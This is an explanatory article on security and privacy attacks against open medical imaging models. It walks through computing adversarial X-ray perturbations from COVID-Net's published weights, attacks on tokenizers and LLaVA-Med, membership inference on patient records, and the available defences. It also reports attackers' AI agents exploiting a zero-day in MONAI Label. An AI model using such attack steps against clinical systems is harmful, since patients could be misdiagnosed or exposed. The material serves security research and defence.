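# Open-source medical AI models as attack targets and the reporting of their vulnerabilities

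## What an open medical AI project publishes and how its flaws differ

An open-source medical AI model is a program for a clinical task, such as spotting pneumonia on a chest X-ray, whose code and trained weights anyone may download, run and change. The weights are numbers learned in training, and they determine the model's output much as the coefficients in a risk formula determine a patient's score. Medicine had freely available formulas long before neural networks. *Open-Source Clinical Machine Learning Models* (Harish, Price and Aphinyanaphongs, 2022) mentions the APACHE II score for intensive care and the Charlson index of accompanying diseases. A doctor can check those formulas by hand, but an image model has millions of weights, and nobody can tell by reading them how the model will treat a particular scan.

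Attackers download the same files as people who want to check or reuse a model, and what they gain depends on which files the project publishes.

### The parts of a release

COVID-Net, a neural network from the first year of the pandemic, is a useful example because its developers released almost everything a project can release. As Wang, Lin and Wong (2020), in *COVID-Net*, describe it, the network sorts chest X-rays into three classes: no infection, an infection other than COVID-19, and COVID-19. The three developers, from the University of Waterloo in Canada and the company DarwinAI, put the following parts online:

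- The code lays out the network's layers and the connections between them. Without weights it is an untrained skeleton that gives meaningless answers.
- The weights fill that skeleton. The version in the paper has 11.75 million of them, and the project later added other sets, including one for grading how badly the disease has affected the lungs.
- The training data are the labelled examples from which the network learned. Wang and colleagues assembled 13,975 X-rays from five public collections and published the scripts, so that anyone can rebuild the dataset. Only 358 of the images, from 266 patients, showed COVID-19.
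- The training recipe records how the developers turned data into weights. They started from a network trained on ordinary photographs, then made 22 passes through the X-rays in batches of 64. They also cut off the top 8 percent of every image, where printed text often appears. With the data and the recipe, an outsider can train a close relative of the model without touching the original weights.
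- The serving software receives an image, prepares it, runs the model and returns the answer. COVID-Net has a command-line script for this and a separate web interface. In a hospital, this is usually the part that other computers on the network can reach.

The COVID-Net developers kept little private. In the README, the code project's introductory page, they ask researchers and health workers to write in for access to one analysis tool, which marks the regions of an X-ray that drove a prediction.

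The instructions for COVID-Net even list the internal names a program needs to access the network's raw scores and its loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. Anyone continuing the training needs those names, because training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and adjust the image to increase the loss.

Releases this complete are uncommon. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (Ong, Struyven and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys of radiology research that found poor sharing of code and models, and often poor documentation of shared code.

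### Why medicine values openness

Wang and colleagues reported that COVID-Net classified 93.3 percent of its test images correctly and detected 91.0 percent of the COVID-19 cases. Those figures are based on few people, since the whole dataset included only 266 COVID-19 patients. Anyone who has the weights can repeat the test on other patients, which is the main scientific argument for publishing them. Harish and colleagues add that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, had no neutral dataset of its own for testing developers' models. They also note that outside investigators have often found faults in proprietary software only well after hospitals were using it widely. People can also rebuild an open model from scratch. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of public code, lists an independent version of COVID-Net that a programmer wrote to reproduce the original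 results.

Local adaptation, which requires access to a model's weights, may matter even more in practice. Ong and colleagues ran a collaborator's model for outlining the choroid, the layer of blood vessels behind the retina, on scans of eyes with age-related macular degeneration. The model had been trained only on healthy eyes, and in one scan it mislabeled a disease-related bulge as part of the choroid. After the team marked up diseased scans by hand and trained the model further on them, its outline nearly matched the human one.

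Open tools also tend to cost less than proprietary ones, Harish and colleagues observe, and health systems in developing countries already run open-source software. According to Google's *Enhancing Medical Image Discovery* (2026), more than 850 teams entered a competition for developers using MedGemma, Google's family of open medical models. The winning entries included a tool for detecting disease outbreaks in West Africa and another for tuberculosis screening. Competition entries show where people want to use such models, but they are weak evidence that clinics rely on them yet. A hospital can also run a downloaded model on its own machines, so patient records need not leave the building.

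However, a hospital that downloads only the code of a free model has to provide the surrounding software and monitoring, which vendors of commercial products usually supply. Harish and colleagues describe an upgrade of the electronic records at NYU Langone Health in New York that changed the inputs to a model. Staff could correct the problem at once because a monitoring system had flagged it. A clinic that chose an open model because it could not afford a commercial one may well lack such a system, and may also lack someone to install security fixes.

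### Open models and tools in use in 2026

Ong and colleagues name RETFound and RETFound Green as open-source foundation models in eye medicine. The developers trained both models broadly on eye images so that others can fine-tune them for particular diseases, and released the architecture and trained weights of each.

Google released MedGemma 2 on 3 December 2026, and Mohta and Golden (2026), in *Introducing MedGemma 2*, present it as a basis for clinical tools that run on servers or offline devices. Hughes (2026) reports in *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers* that the model's training covered electronic health records and medical literature. "Open weights" describes the MedGemma family more exactly than "open source", the term journalists sometimes use. Under Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024), the code carries a standard open-source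 licence, but the weights come with restrictions on use. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* lists kinds of training data, such as de-identified chest X-rays and photographs of skin. The restrictions on the weights make little difference to security, because anyone who has the weights can study them, whether or not they intend to obey the terms.

MONAI (Medical Open Network for AI) is a toolkit rather than a model. Developers use it to load scans and to train and package models. Research teams use a companion server, MONAI Label, to mark up medical images with the help of AI. Both were still in use in 2026 and had security flaws that year.

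Ecosyste.ms' *lindawangg / COVID-Net* showed in 2024 that COVID-Net's code had last changed about a year earlier. It also listed 480 forks, which are copies other people had made to work on. A correction to the original reaches those copies only if their owners fetch it.

### Software flaws and model weaknesses

A software flaw is a mistake in ordinary program code that a code change can repair. MONAI had a clear example in January 2026. The toolkit can download compressed packages and unpack them into a folder. In an attack called path traversal, an attacker names the files inside a package so that unpacking them overwrites something outside that folder. According to CVELogic's *CVE-2026-21851* (2026), MONAI already had a function that checks for such names, and similar download routines used it, but one routine did not. A single code change fixed the flaw.

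A model weakness is a way to make the trained model give wrong or revealing output, even though the code may be correct. A model can be sensitive to tiny changes even when nobody is attacking it. When Ong and colleagues exported the same retinal scan in three file formats, differences of a few pixel values, hard to notice by eye, were enough to make the model break up the outline of the retina in one version and miss a membrane in another. An adversarial example exploits this kind of sensitivity. It is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make the model misread it. For COVID-Net, researchers used the published weights to compute a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern that makes the network misread most of the X-rays to which it is added.

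Developers can't fix a model's weakness to misleading inputs by correcting a line of code, because no line is wrong. They can retrain the model to resist known attacks, but other inputs will usually mislead the retrained model. The usual security routine of finding a mistake, releasing a corrected version and telling everyone to update therefore works much better for software flaws than for model weaknesses.

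A single incident can involve both the software and the model. An attacker who uses a path traversal flaw to write files on a server could, in principle, replace the model's weights file and cause wrong diagnoses.

Attacks on the model also differ in the access they require. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the weights and uses them to calculate, for every pixel, whether making it slightly lighter or darker pushes the output towards the wrong class. In a black-box attack, the attacker works without the weights, either by sending many images to the running system and studying its outputs, or by computing the attack on a stand-in model and hoping it also works on the target, which is called transfer. A project that publishes its data and recipe but keeps its weights private still gives attackers good material for building a stand-in.

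### The vocabulary of security reports

Software security has developed its procedures over decades. In one of them, coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw privately tells the maintainers, who look after a public code project and decide what goes into each release. The finder and the maintainers agree on when to make the flaw public, so that the maintainers have time to write a fix before attackers learn of it.

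A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before the maintainers know of it. In September 2026, an attacker's AI agents found one in MONAI Label during an intrusion at a university in East Asia (Constantin, 2026, *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*). Amazon, whose security staff uncovered the intrusion, could not be certain that the flaw was new. The company inferred this because there was no earlier fix, advisory or mention in the public databases (IANS, 2026, *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day*).

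CVE, the main public catalogue of software flaws, gives each known flaw an identifying number. For example, an older path traversal flaw in the MONAI toolkit is CVE-2025-58755. GCVE's *CVE-2025-58755* (2025) shows that GitHub, which hosts the project's code, reserved the number on 4 September 2025 and published the entry four days later. The maintainers' own notice of a flaw, called an advisory, describes the problem, the affected versions and the remedy. For this flaw, GCVE's *GHSA-x6ww-pf9m-m73m* lists every version up to 1.5.0 as affected and 1.5.1 as fixed.

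Most entries also carry a severity score from 0 to 10, calculated from a handful of ratings using a published formula, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. OSV's *CVE-2025-58755* (2025) lists the ratings for the older MONAI flaw. An attacker can exploit it over a network with a simple attack that requires only basic access rights and no action by a victim, and the damage to the system's secrecy, integrity and availability is high. These ratings give a score of 8.8. If the attack required no access rights, the score would be 9.8. *AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical Imaging Software and Took Root* (Faisal, 2026) reports that score for the flaw in MONAI Label, which runs without a login by default.

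The score measures how bad an attack would be, but not how likely one is. In October 2026, a separate statistical estimate in the GCVE record put the chance of anyone exploiting the 8.8 flaw within 30 days at about 0.6 percent. The score's formula also doesn't account for a wrong diagnosis.

### Research models, medical devices and downstream users

Whether a flaw can hurt a patient depends largely on who runs the model and for what. A regulated medical device has been cleared by an authority such as the FDA for a stated clinical purpose. A research model has no such clearance, and COVID-Net's developers offered theirs as a reference for others to build on. Google took a similar position on the versions before MedGemma 2. Google's *MedGemma* describes the model as not "yet clinical-grade" and tells developers to validate it for their own purpose.

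That leaves clinical use to the downstream user, meaning the hospital, researcher or manufacturer that builds on a published model or tool. Taiwan's health insurer, for example, applied MedGemma to more than 30,000 pathology reports on lung cancer surgery, according to The Decoder's *Google's MedGemma 1.5 brings 3D CT and MRI analysis*. Google's terms of use require downstream users to seek any applicable regulatory authorisation and prohibit any use that could lead a regulator to treat Google as the device's "manufacturer".

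The maintainers of an open project often do not know who their users are, because people can download the files without identifying themselves. The maintainers can fix a software flaw and publish a new version, but a hospital using the model has to install it. For a model weakness, they may have no fix to release, and only the hospital knows whether a doctor also checks the X-rays.

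## Computing a misleading X-ray from published weights

On 1 May 2020, Hirano, Koga and Takemoto of the Kyushu Institute of Technology in Japan copied COVID-Net's public repository, downloaded two of its trained models and assembled its dataset by following the project's instructions. They used the models' weights to compute faint patterns that made both models misread most X-rays. They posted a preprint the same month, and the journal PLOS ONE published the paper, *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases from chest X-ray*, in December 2020.

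COVIDNet-CXR Small correctly classified 92.6 percent of 231 clean test images, and COVIDNet-CXR Large correctly classified 94.4 percent. Of those images, 31 showed COVID-19, 100 showed pneumonia from other causes and 100 showed healthy lungs.

### From the gradient to a change in every pixel

The attack depends on the gradient, a list with one number for each pixel. Each number is the rate at which the model's loss, its measure of error, rises as that pixel gets lighter. If the number is negative, darkening the pixel raises the loss. Ordinary machine-learning software calculates the whole list in one backward pass through the network, but it needs the weights.

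Hirano and colleagues turned the gradient into a change to the image with the fast gradient sign method, which keeps only the sign of each number:

$$\hat{\rho} = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, C(x))\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $C(x)$ is the class the model assigns to it, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla_x$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and $\epsilon$ is a small step. The formula makes each pixel lighter or darker by $\epsilon$, whichever raises the loss. Because it uses the model's answer $C(x)$, the attacker doesn't need to know the true diagnosis. To push the image toward a chosen class $y$, the attacker replaces $C(x)$ with $y$ and reverses the sign, so each pixel moves in the direction that lowers the loss for $y$.

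A made-up example shows why such small steps matter. Suppose an image has 50,000 pixels, and changing any one of them by one grey level shifts the loss by 0.0001. If every pixel changes in the direction that raises the loss, the shifts add up to 5, which is a large increase for a model that had given the correct answer a high probability. If the pixels change in random directions, most of the shifts cancel and the total is typically about 0.02. The shifts in a real network don't add up this neatly, but the example explains why a computed pattern can make a model fail when random noise of the same strength barely affects it.

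### One pattern for every X-ray

With the formula alone, an attacker would have to compute a new pattern for each patient. Hirano and colleagues wanted a universal perturbation, so they ran the formula inside a loop over the 13,569 training images:

1. Start with an empty pattern.
2. Pick a training image at random and add the current pattern to it. If the model's answer already differs from its answer for the clean image, go on to the next image.
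3. Otherwise, compute a fast gradient sign step for the altered image and add that step too.
4. If the model's answer now changes, keep the step as part of the pattern, and trim the pattern back to the size limit. If it doesn't change, drop the step.
5. Carry on through the images, up to a maximum of 15 iterations.

For a targeted attack, the loop instead checks whether the model gives the class the attacker wants.

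The size limit keeps the pattern faint. The researchers set it relative to the brightest pixel in an X-ray, which averaged 237 on a scale that runs to 255. A limit of 2 percent allows each pixel to change by up to 4.7 grey levels, and a limit of 1 percent allows up to 2.4. Limiting the combined size of all the changes, instead of the largest single change, gave broadly similar results. The researchers describe the patterns as almost imperceptible and show example images, but they report no test with radiologists.

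### What the success rates mean

At the 2 percent limit, the pattern changed the Small model's answer for 87.4 percent of the test images and the Large model's for 85.7 percent. Random noise of the same size changed 13.4 to 22.1 percent of answers. At the 1 percent limit, the attack changed 58 to 65 percent of the Small model's answers and 77 to 81 percent of the Large model's, while noise changed at most 3.9 percent. The patterns had these effects on X-rays that had not been used to build them.

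The figures of 87.4 and 85.7 percent are less informative than they look because they depend on the share of COVID-19 images in the test set. At the 2 percent limit, both models labeled almost every image COVID-19. A program that always gave this answer would be wrong for the 200 of 231 test images that showed something else, or 86.6 percent. The attack therefore had almost no images left to push toward COVID-19, which explains why both versions of the size limit gave exactly the same percentages. If half the test images had shown COVID-19, labeling them all COVID-19 would have given a figure of about 50 percent.

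Hirano and colleagues define their "fooling rate" as the share of images that the model does not assign to the true class, but their reported numbers make sense only if the rate counts changes from the model's answers on the clean images. In one test, random noise at the 1 percent limit gave the Small model a rate of only 0.4 percent, or a single image, although the model was already wrong about 7.4 percent of clean images. The numbers closely fit this second definition. According to the results that Wang and colleagues published with COVID-Net, the Small model recognised 87.1 percent of the COVID-19 images, which is 27 of 31. If it also mistook two other clean images for COVID-19, turning every answer into COVID-19 would change 202 of 231 answers, or 87.4 percent.

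Hirano and colleagues suggest that the loop ended up at COVID-19 because only 152 of the training images showed the disease, and an attack designed to change as many answers as possible does best by pushing every image into such a rare class. The developers had also given this class extra weight in training, which may have made the model more likely to predict it. This untargeted attack would cause false alarms rather than missed infections, and a clinic would probably notice if its software started reporting COVID-19 in every patient.

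Targeted patterns are more worrying because they can hide disease. At the 2 percent limit, between 93.9 and 100 percent of test images ended up in the class the researchers had chosen. However, this success rate includes images that belonged to the class from the start. The figures below are for the Small model, with the limit on each pixel:

| Target class | Images truly in the class | Random noise, 2% limit | Attack, 1% limit | Attack, 2% limit |
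|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 43.3% | 39.4% | 64.9% | 96.1% |
| Pneumonia | 43.3% | 37.7% | 61.9% | 98.3% |
| COVID-19 | 13.4% | 22.9% | 84.0% | 100% |

Random noise scores nearly 40 percent for "normal" and "pneumonia", mostly because the score counts images that the model already gave those labels. The attack at the 2 percent limit still works after allowing for this. Its weakest result, 93.9 percent for "normal" on the Large model, means that the model labelled 217 images normal. Even if those included all 100 healthy images, the pattern made the model call at least 117 of the 131 diseased images normal.

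Hiding COVID-19 depended a good deal on the strength of the pattern. At the 1 percent limit, the Small model still recognised almost all the COVID-19 images when the researchers tried to make it label them "normal" or "pneumonia". At 2 percent, it missed nearly all of them. The test included only 31 COVID-19 images, so these results are a rough guide to the strength at which the model fails.

Hirano and colleagues also compared COVID-Net with networks that classify everyday photographs. Attacks on those networks need patterns of 5 percent or more to succeed over 80 percent of the time. One explanation they offer, but don't test, is that chest X-rays look much alike, so many lie close to the boundary between two classes.

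### Retraining the model on attacked images

The same researchers tried to repair the Small model by adversarial training, which is further training on altered images with their correct labels. They computed ten universal patterns, added one at random to each image in half of the training set, and trained the model for five more passes. Then they computed a new pattern against the retrained model to see whether the attack still worked. They repeated this procedure five times.

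Misreadings at the 2 percent limit fell from 87.4 to 22.1 percent, and accuracy on clean images stayed at about 90 percent. Almost all the remaining misreadings were of pneumonia images. The retrained model still misread 45 percent of these but handled healthy and COVID-19 images well. In a separate run at the 1 percent limit, patterns designed to make the model answer COVID-19 succeeded 16.5 percent of the time, down from 84.0 percent. That is close to the 13.4 percent of images that really show COVID-19, although the model still labeled 15 percent of the pneumonia images as COVID-19.

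Computing a new pattern each time made this a fairer test than reusing the old ones. But the same algorithm produced both the new patterns and the training examples, and an attacker could use a different one. Hirano and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had already broken defences of this kind, and that the retraining required a lot of computation.

### What a real attacker would need

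An attacker needs the weights only to compute the pattern. To use it, the attacker must be able to change an image after it is taken and before the model reads it. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) mentions several places where this could happen, including image-processing software and the connections between hospital systems. A universal pattern is useful there because an intruder can add the same numbers to every image that passes through. Medical images are also taken in standard ways, so an attacker need not allow for changes in lighting or position, according to *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 review of attacks in eye medicine.

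An intruder who can rewrite scans could also make visible changes. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers inserted visible signs of disease into scans or removed them. Such changes could deceive a doctor as well as the software. A faint pattern is most useful when the software's answer decides something by itself, or when a person will look at the image and must not notice anything odd.

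People who submit images legitimately have the easiest access. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Science, 2019), Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues imagine an insurer that pays for a mole's removal only if a classifier identifies it as melanoma. A dishonest clinic might first send in photographs of other patients' moles. Once the insurer checks for that, the clinic could alter the right patient's photograph instead. The researchers had already shown that this kind of alteration works. A classifier identified a mole as benign with more than 99 percent confidence, but after they added a computed pattern to the image, it classified the mole as malignant with 100 percent confidence.

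Money is the obvious motive, and Finlayson and colleagues describe medical fraud as a $250 billion industry. If a regulator let software measure the results of a trial, a drug company might also alter the images taken after treatment. Finlayson and colleagues also include a more sympathetic case, in which a doctor adds chosen phrases to a record because an algorithm would otherwise deny a patient a badly needed painkiller.

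These motives fit COVID-Net poorly. Hirano and colleagues suggest that an attacker could push the number of recorded COVID-19 cases up or down, and so affect public behaviour and the economy. The attacker would need access to X-rays at many hospitals that all relied on the model. Health services also mainly used PCR tests to find cases, as Hirano and colleagues note.

Finlayson and colleagues reported in 2019 that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack of this type in health care, though cruder manipulation of billing records was common. They proposed a precaution that doesn't depend on the model. The camera or scanner computes a digital fingerprint when it captures an image, and a later check shows whether anyone has changed the file. This would catch the COVID-Net patterns if the intruder could not also replace the fingerprint, but it would not catch someone who cheats while taking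 the picture. Finlayson and colleagues note that rotating an image to a carefully chosen angle can fool some models, and a dermatologist can choose the angle of the camera.

### Newer open models

Wang and colleagues released three newer COVID-Net models, trained with 473 COVID-19 images, on 26 June 2020, so the versions that Hirano's team attacked were out of date well before the journal published the team's paper. But more recent experiments show that larger and more accurate medical models have the same kind of weakness.

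A different group, Wang, Yang and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested seven models that anyone can download in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025). These models turn microscope images of tissue into features, which are lists of numbers that smaller programs use to make a diagnosis. For one of the models, UNI2-h, the researchers computed a single pattern that could be added to any image to change its features as much as possible, which requires no diagnostic labels. A simple classifier that used the features to sort tissue into nine types fell from 97.37 percent accuracy to 12.27 percent, about what guessing would achieve.

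Computing the pattern took 900 images and about 13 minutes on a workstation with one consumer graphics card. The pattern changed pixels by up to 20 grey levels, more than the patterns for COVID-Net did, but random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. The computed pattern also lowered the accuracy of the other six models. On a separate collection of tumour images, accuracy dropped by only about 20 percent, so a pattern that works on one hospital's slides may work much less well on another's.

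Loughzali and colleagues attacked four open image tokenizers, a type of component that many newer systems share. A tokenizer converts an image into a short series of codes. Another program can then turn the codes back into an image for a classifier, classify the codes directly, or pass them to a model that answers questions in words. The researchers used chest X-rays, retinal photographs and close-up images of skin. They measured the damage by the AUC, the probability that a system gives a diseased image a higher score than a healthy one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

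In one attack, the researchers used the correct diagnoses and the classifier's gradients to compute a change of about one grey level per pixel. Classifiers that worked on the rebuilt images had AUCs between 0.85 and 0.95 before the attack and at most 0.013 after it, so they almost always ranked healthy images as more suspicious than diseased ones. Systems that classified the codes directly kept AUCs of 0.74 to 0.78. A different attack, computed from the tokenizer's public weights without any diagnoses, mainly affected classification from the codes when used on MedITok, a tokenizer trained on medical images. The AUC from the codes fell from 0.919 to 0.239, while classifiers of the rebuilt images still scored 0.923. A developer who tested only one of these uses could easily conclude that the tokenizer was safe.

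Loughzali and colleagues then tried the label-free attack on LLaVA-Med, a model that answers questions about medical images, which was set up to read them with MedITok. With changes of about four grey levels, only 1 percent of its answers survived. It reported advanced diabetic disease in a healthy retina and described a malignant skin lesion as benign. The attackers needed neither the question nor the language model's weights. This test used only 20 images from each collection and one question-answering model, so the exact rate may differ elsewhere, but the effect is far too large to be due to chance.

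The researchers also ran a control attack that changed nearly all the codes but pushed each one only until it changed. It left 98 percent of LLaVA-Med's answers intact. The harm came from how far the image's internal representation moved, so a monitor that only counted changed codes would not distinguish a harmless alteration from a dangerous one. Medical training did not protect MedITok, which was the most accurate of the four on clean codes but lost the most under the label-free attack. UniTok, which has the same design but learned from general images, fell only from 0.907 to 0.721.

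Some newer attacks redraw the X-ray instead of adding a pattern to it. Pal and colleagues used an image generator to redraw chest X-rays with slight differences, adjusting the generator's text input until a classifier failed. Across three networks that look for several diseases at once, AUCs fell from about 0.78–0.83 to 0.44–0.49. A clinician gave the same reading of the original and the redrawn image in 73.8 percent of these cases. In the rest, the clinician's reading changed too, so the classifier may have been right to change its answer. In a simpler test with a single lung condition, the clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9 percent of images.

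An attacker may not need the target's weights. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) computed image changes on stand-in models that also misled open medical models and closed commercial ones.

### How well current defences hold

Adversarial training is still the main defence, and researchers now better understand why it tends to reduce accuracy. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) altered training images so that a model misread each one as a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the images with those wrong classes. To a specialist, the result would look like ordinary images with the wrong labels. Yet a new model trained on them scored 81.6 percent on clean, correctly labelled X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50 percent. The faint patterns that attackers manipulate evidently carry real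 information about the diagnosis. A model trained to ignore them is harder to fool but has less information for making the diagnosis.

Mouton and colleagues measured the trade-off on five sets of small medical images, allowing changes of up to four grey levels. Under AutoAttack, a demanding collection of attacks, ordinary models got practically every image wrong, while adversarially trained models still got 57 to 74 percent right. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 percentage points. On most of the datasets, it also made models perform better under blur, noise and compression, which could justify the lost accuracy even at a hospital that is never attacked. However, the images were only 32 pixels wide, and the training took about ten times as much computing as usual.

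Results on larger images vary widely. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, hardened a model that links chest X-rays with written reports. On one standard collection, its AUC was 0.876 for clean images and 0.724 under projected gradient descent, an attack that repeats small gradient steps, trimming the result to the size limit each time. The limit here was one grey level per pixel. Adversarial training helped Pal and colleagues' classifier much less. Its AUC under the same type of attack rose from 0.496 to 0.599, compared with 0.799 on clean images. Against their redrawn X-rays it reached only 0.536, and blurring or compressing the images first helped even less.

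*SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging result. Projected gradient descent cut the accuracy of ordinary models for answering questions about medical images from 95 percent to about 25 percent, while a model that combined adversarial training with reinforcement learning was still 84.45 percent accurate. But resisting one known attack is weak evidence of safety, because a serious attacker will adapt to the defence.

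Loughzali and colleagues tried six defences, and none protected both the rebuilt images and the codes for any of the tokenizers. Adding random noise to the input looked best for MedITok's codes, raising the AUC from 0.104 to 0.828 under attacks that changed pixels by about four grey levels, but it did almost nothing for two of the other tokenizers. Retraining the part that rebuilds the image seemed to work well until the researchers designed an attack against that defence, which cut the AUC to roughly zero on three of the four tokenizers.

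One of the six defences, which adds noise to the codes and takes a majority vote, mathematically guarantees that changes below a certain size cannot alter the answer, but the answer can still be wrong. On two of the three image collections, the researchers could certify at least 98 percent of one tokenizer's answers, and exactly half of those answers were correct, no better than chance.

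## Patient privacy and altered copies of published models

Besides producing misleading images, an attacker can use a downloaded model to test whether a particular patient's record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. The attacker can also change the model's weights and distribute the altered copy as the original.

### How confidence reveals membership

A model is usually slightly more confident about a record from its training data than about a similar record it has never processed. High confidence alone is weak evidence that a record was in the training data, because any good model will be confident about an X-ray with obvious pneumonia. An attacker also needs to know how confident the model would be if it hadn't been trained on that record. The attacker can estimate this using reference models, which are similar models they have trained or downloaded.

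A made-up patient, Anna, has a chest X-ray that shows pneumonia. Reference models trained without her X-ray typically give a 78 percent probability of pneumonia, and those trained with it give 92 percent. The target model gives 91 percent. The attacker converts each probability $p$ into $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which spreads out the values close to 100 percent. The two typical scores become 1.27 and 2.44, and the target's becomes 2.31. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, a model trained on Anna's X-ray is almost nine times as likely to give this score as one trained without it.

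That is strong evidence, but its effect depends on what the attacker already believed. An attacker who started out 50 percent sure that Anna's X-ray was in the training data would now be about 90 percent sure, while one who started at 1 percent would rise only to about 8 percent.

### The risk to individual patients

Earlier studies mostly measured how well such attacks work on average, and the averages looked reassuring. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured the risk for each patient. They used seven clinical datasets, ranging from 16,523 skin images to 418,007 emergency department records, with chest X-rays, mammograms, retinal images and electrocardiograms (ECGs) among the others. For each dataset they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, so that about 100 models had learned from any given record and about 100 had not.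 They then calculated a score for the record:

$$\hat\theta = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{in}-\mu_{out}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{in}^2+\sigma_{out}^2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the converted confidence scores in the two groups of models, and $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability. The score is an AUC, the probability that a model trained on the record has higher confidence on it than a model trained without it. Anna's score would be 0.95. If training on another patient's X-ray raised the typical confidence only from 90 to 90.5 percent, that patient's score would be 0.53, barely better than a coin toss. A patient with several records gets the highest of their scores, since identifying one record is enough.

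In every dataset, the average score was close to that of random guessing, but a small group of patients had very high scores. The size of this group depended heavily on the model. For the skin images, no patient reached 0.95 with the smallest network, about 1 in 10,000 did with a larger one, and 1 in 1,000 did with a larger model of a different type. The share rose to 1 in 10 when that last type of model used images with twice the width and height, so finer detail may matter as well as the number of weights. One collection of chest X-rays showed a similar but weaker trend.

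Patients from small groups were often at higher risk. Among the 1 percent of emergency records that were easiest to identify, records of patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were 126 percent more common than in the whole dataset, and records of Black patients were 31 percent more common. In the mammography data, images with findings suspicious for cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most exposed records as overall, although the models had been trained only to grade breast density. A model can learn less about unusual records from patterns they share with others, so it tends to memorise them individually.

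### What the attacker must have, and what they learn

*Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), an announcement from the Technical University of Munich, says an attacker needs access to the model, the patient's record, and computers running models based on similar data. The attacker doesn't need the target model's weights. Access to a single answer with its confidence score can be enough, so a model behind a hospital's web interface is also exposed.

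*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on language models, concludes that membership inference is only marginally stronger when the weights are open. Publication mainly makes the attack more convenient, because attackers can run a downloaded model as often as they like without anyone noticing and can use other published models as references.

Knolle and colleagues showed this with TorchXRayVision, a public library of chest X-ray models. They attacked two of its models using a third as the only reference. The attacks required no training and no graphics processor, and reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65 across 50,000 images. However, all the training images came from one hospital and the rest from another, so differences between the hospitals may account for part of the result. A real attacker would often face such differences too.

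The attacker needs the patient's record, which limits the harm, since someone who has Anna's X-ray already knows a good deal about her. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) argues that detecting membership is not by itself a privacy risk, especially if the training records had no names, and that the attack would be far more worrying if it worked with much less information. It does for some patients in the emergency data, who kept high scores when Knolle and colleagues used only 20 items, such as age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. Some ECG patients also kept high scores when the attacker had only one of the recording's 12 channels.

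What the attacker learns depends on who was in the training data. Membership in a general collection of chest X-rays may reveal almost nothing. But if a model predicts how cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy from routine blood tests, membership reveals that the person has or had cancer. TUM gives the hypothetical example of an insurer that uses this information to charge a former patient more. An attack on COVID-Net would expose less, because its training images are public and an attacker could search them directly.

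Memorisation can also affect patients when nobody is attacking the model. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained models on patients' older records and tested them on the same patients' newer ones. Most of the resulting changes in predictions were small, but some exceeded 70 percentage points, and they detected effects in ECGs recorded over 25 years later. When patients returned with a new disease, models trained on their older records missed it more often. The increase in missed diagnoses was modest and came from a simulation with an unusually large share of new disease, so it doesn't show how often patients would be harmed in practice.

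### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence a model. During training, the software works out how each record would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the combined update. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, give the formal guarantee:

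$$\Pr[M(D)\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\delta$$

$D$ and $D'$ are two datasets that differ by one record, $M$ is the training procedure, and $O$ is any set of models it might produce. The privacy budget is $\varepsilon$, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. With $\varepsilon = 1$, including Anna's X-ray can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance, so the ninefold evidence in her example would be practically ruled out. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the factor is about 22,000, which is a weak formal guarantee even if real attacks do not come close to the limit.

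This protection suits open models because it applies to the weights themselves. Publishing the weights or querying the model repeatedly does not use up any more of the privacy budget. A hospital that trains the model further on its own patients' data has to protect those patients separately.

The cost is lower accuracy. Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 studies and found that models often remained clinically useful with $\varepsilon$ around 10, but frequently lost a lot of accuracy around 1. Their review includes these results:

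| Task and measure | No protection | Moderate protection | Strict protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, AUC | 0.897 | 0.874 (ε = 7.9) | 0.840 (ε = 0.5) |
| Abdominal CT, AUC | 0.997 | 0.993 (ε = 8) | 0.920 (ε = 0.5) |
| Speech disorders, accuracy | 99% | 95% (ε = 7.5) | 88% (ε = 0.9) |
| Close-up skin images, accuracy | 69% | 61% (ε = 10) | 43% (ε = 3) |

These figures are hard to square with a comment in TUM's announcement that differential privacy does not affect the model's calculations.

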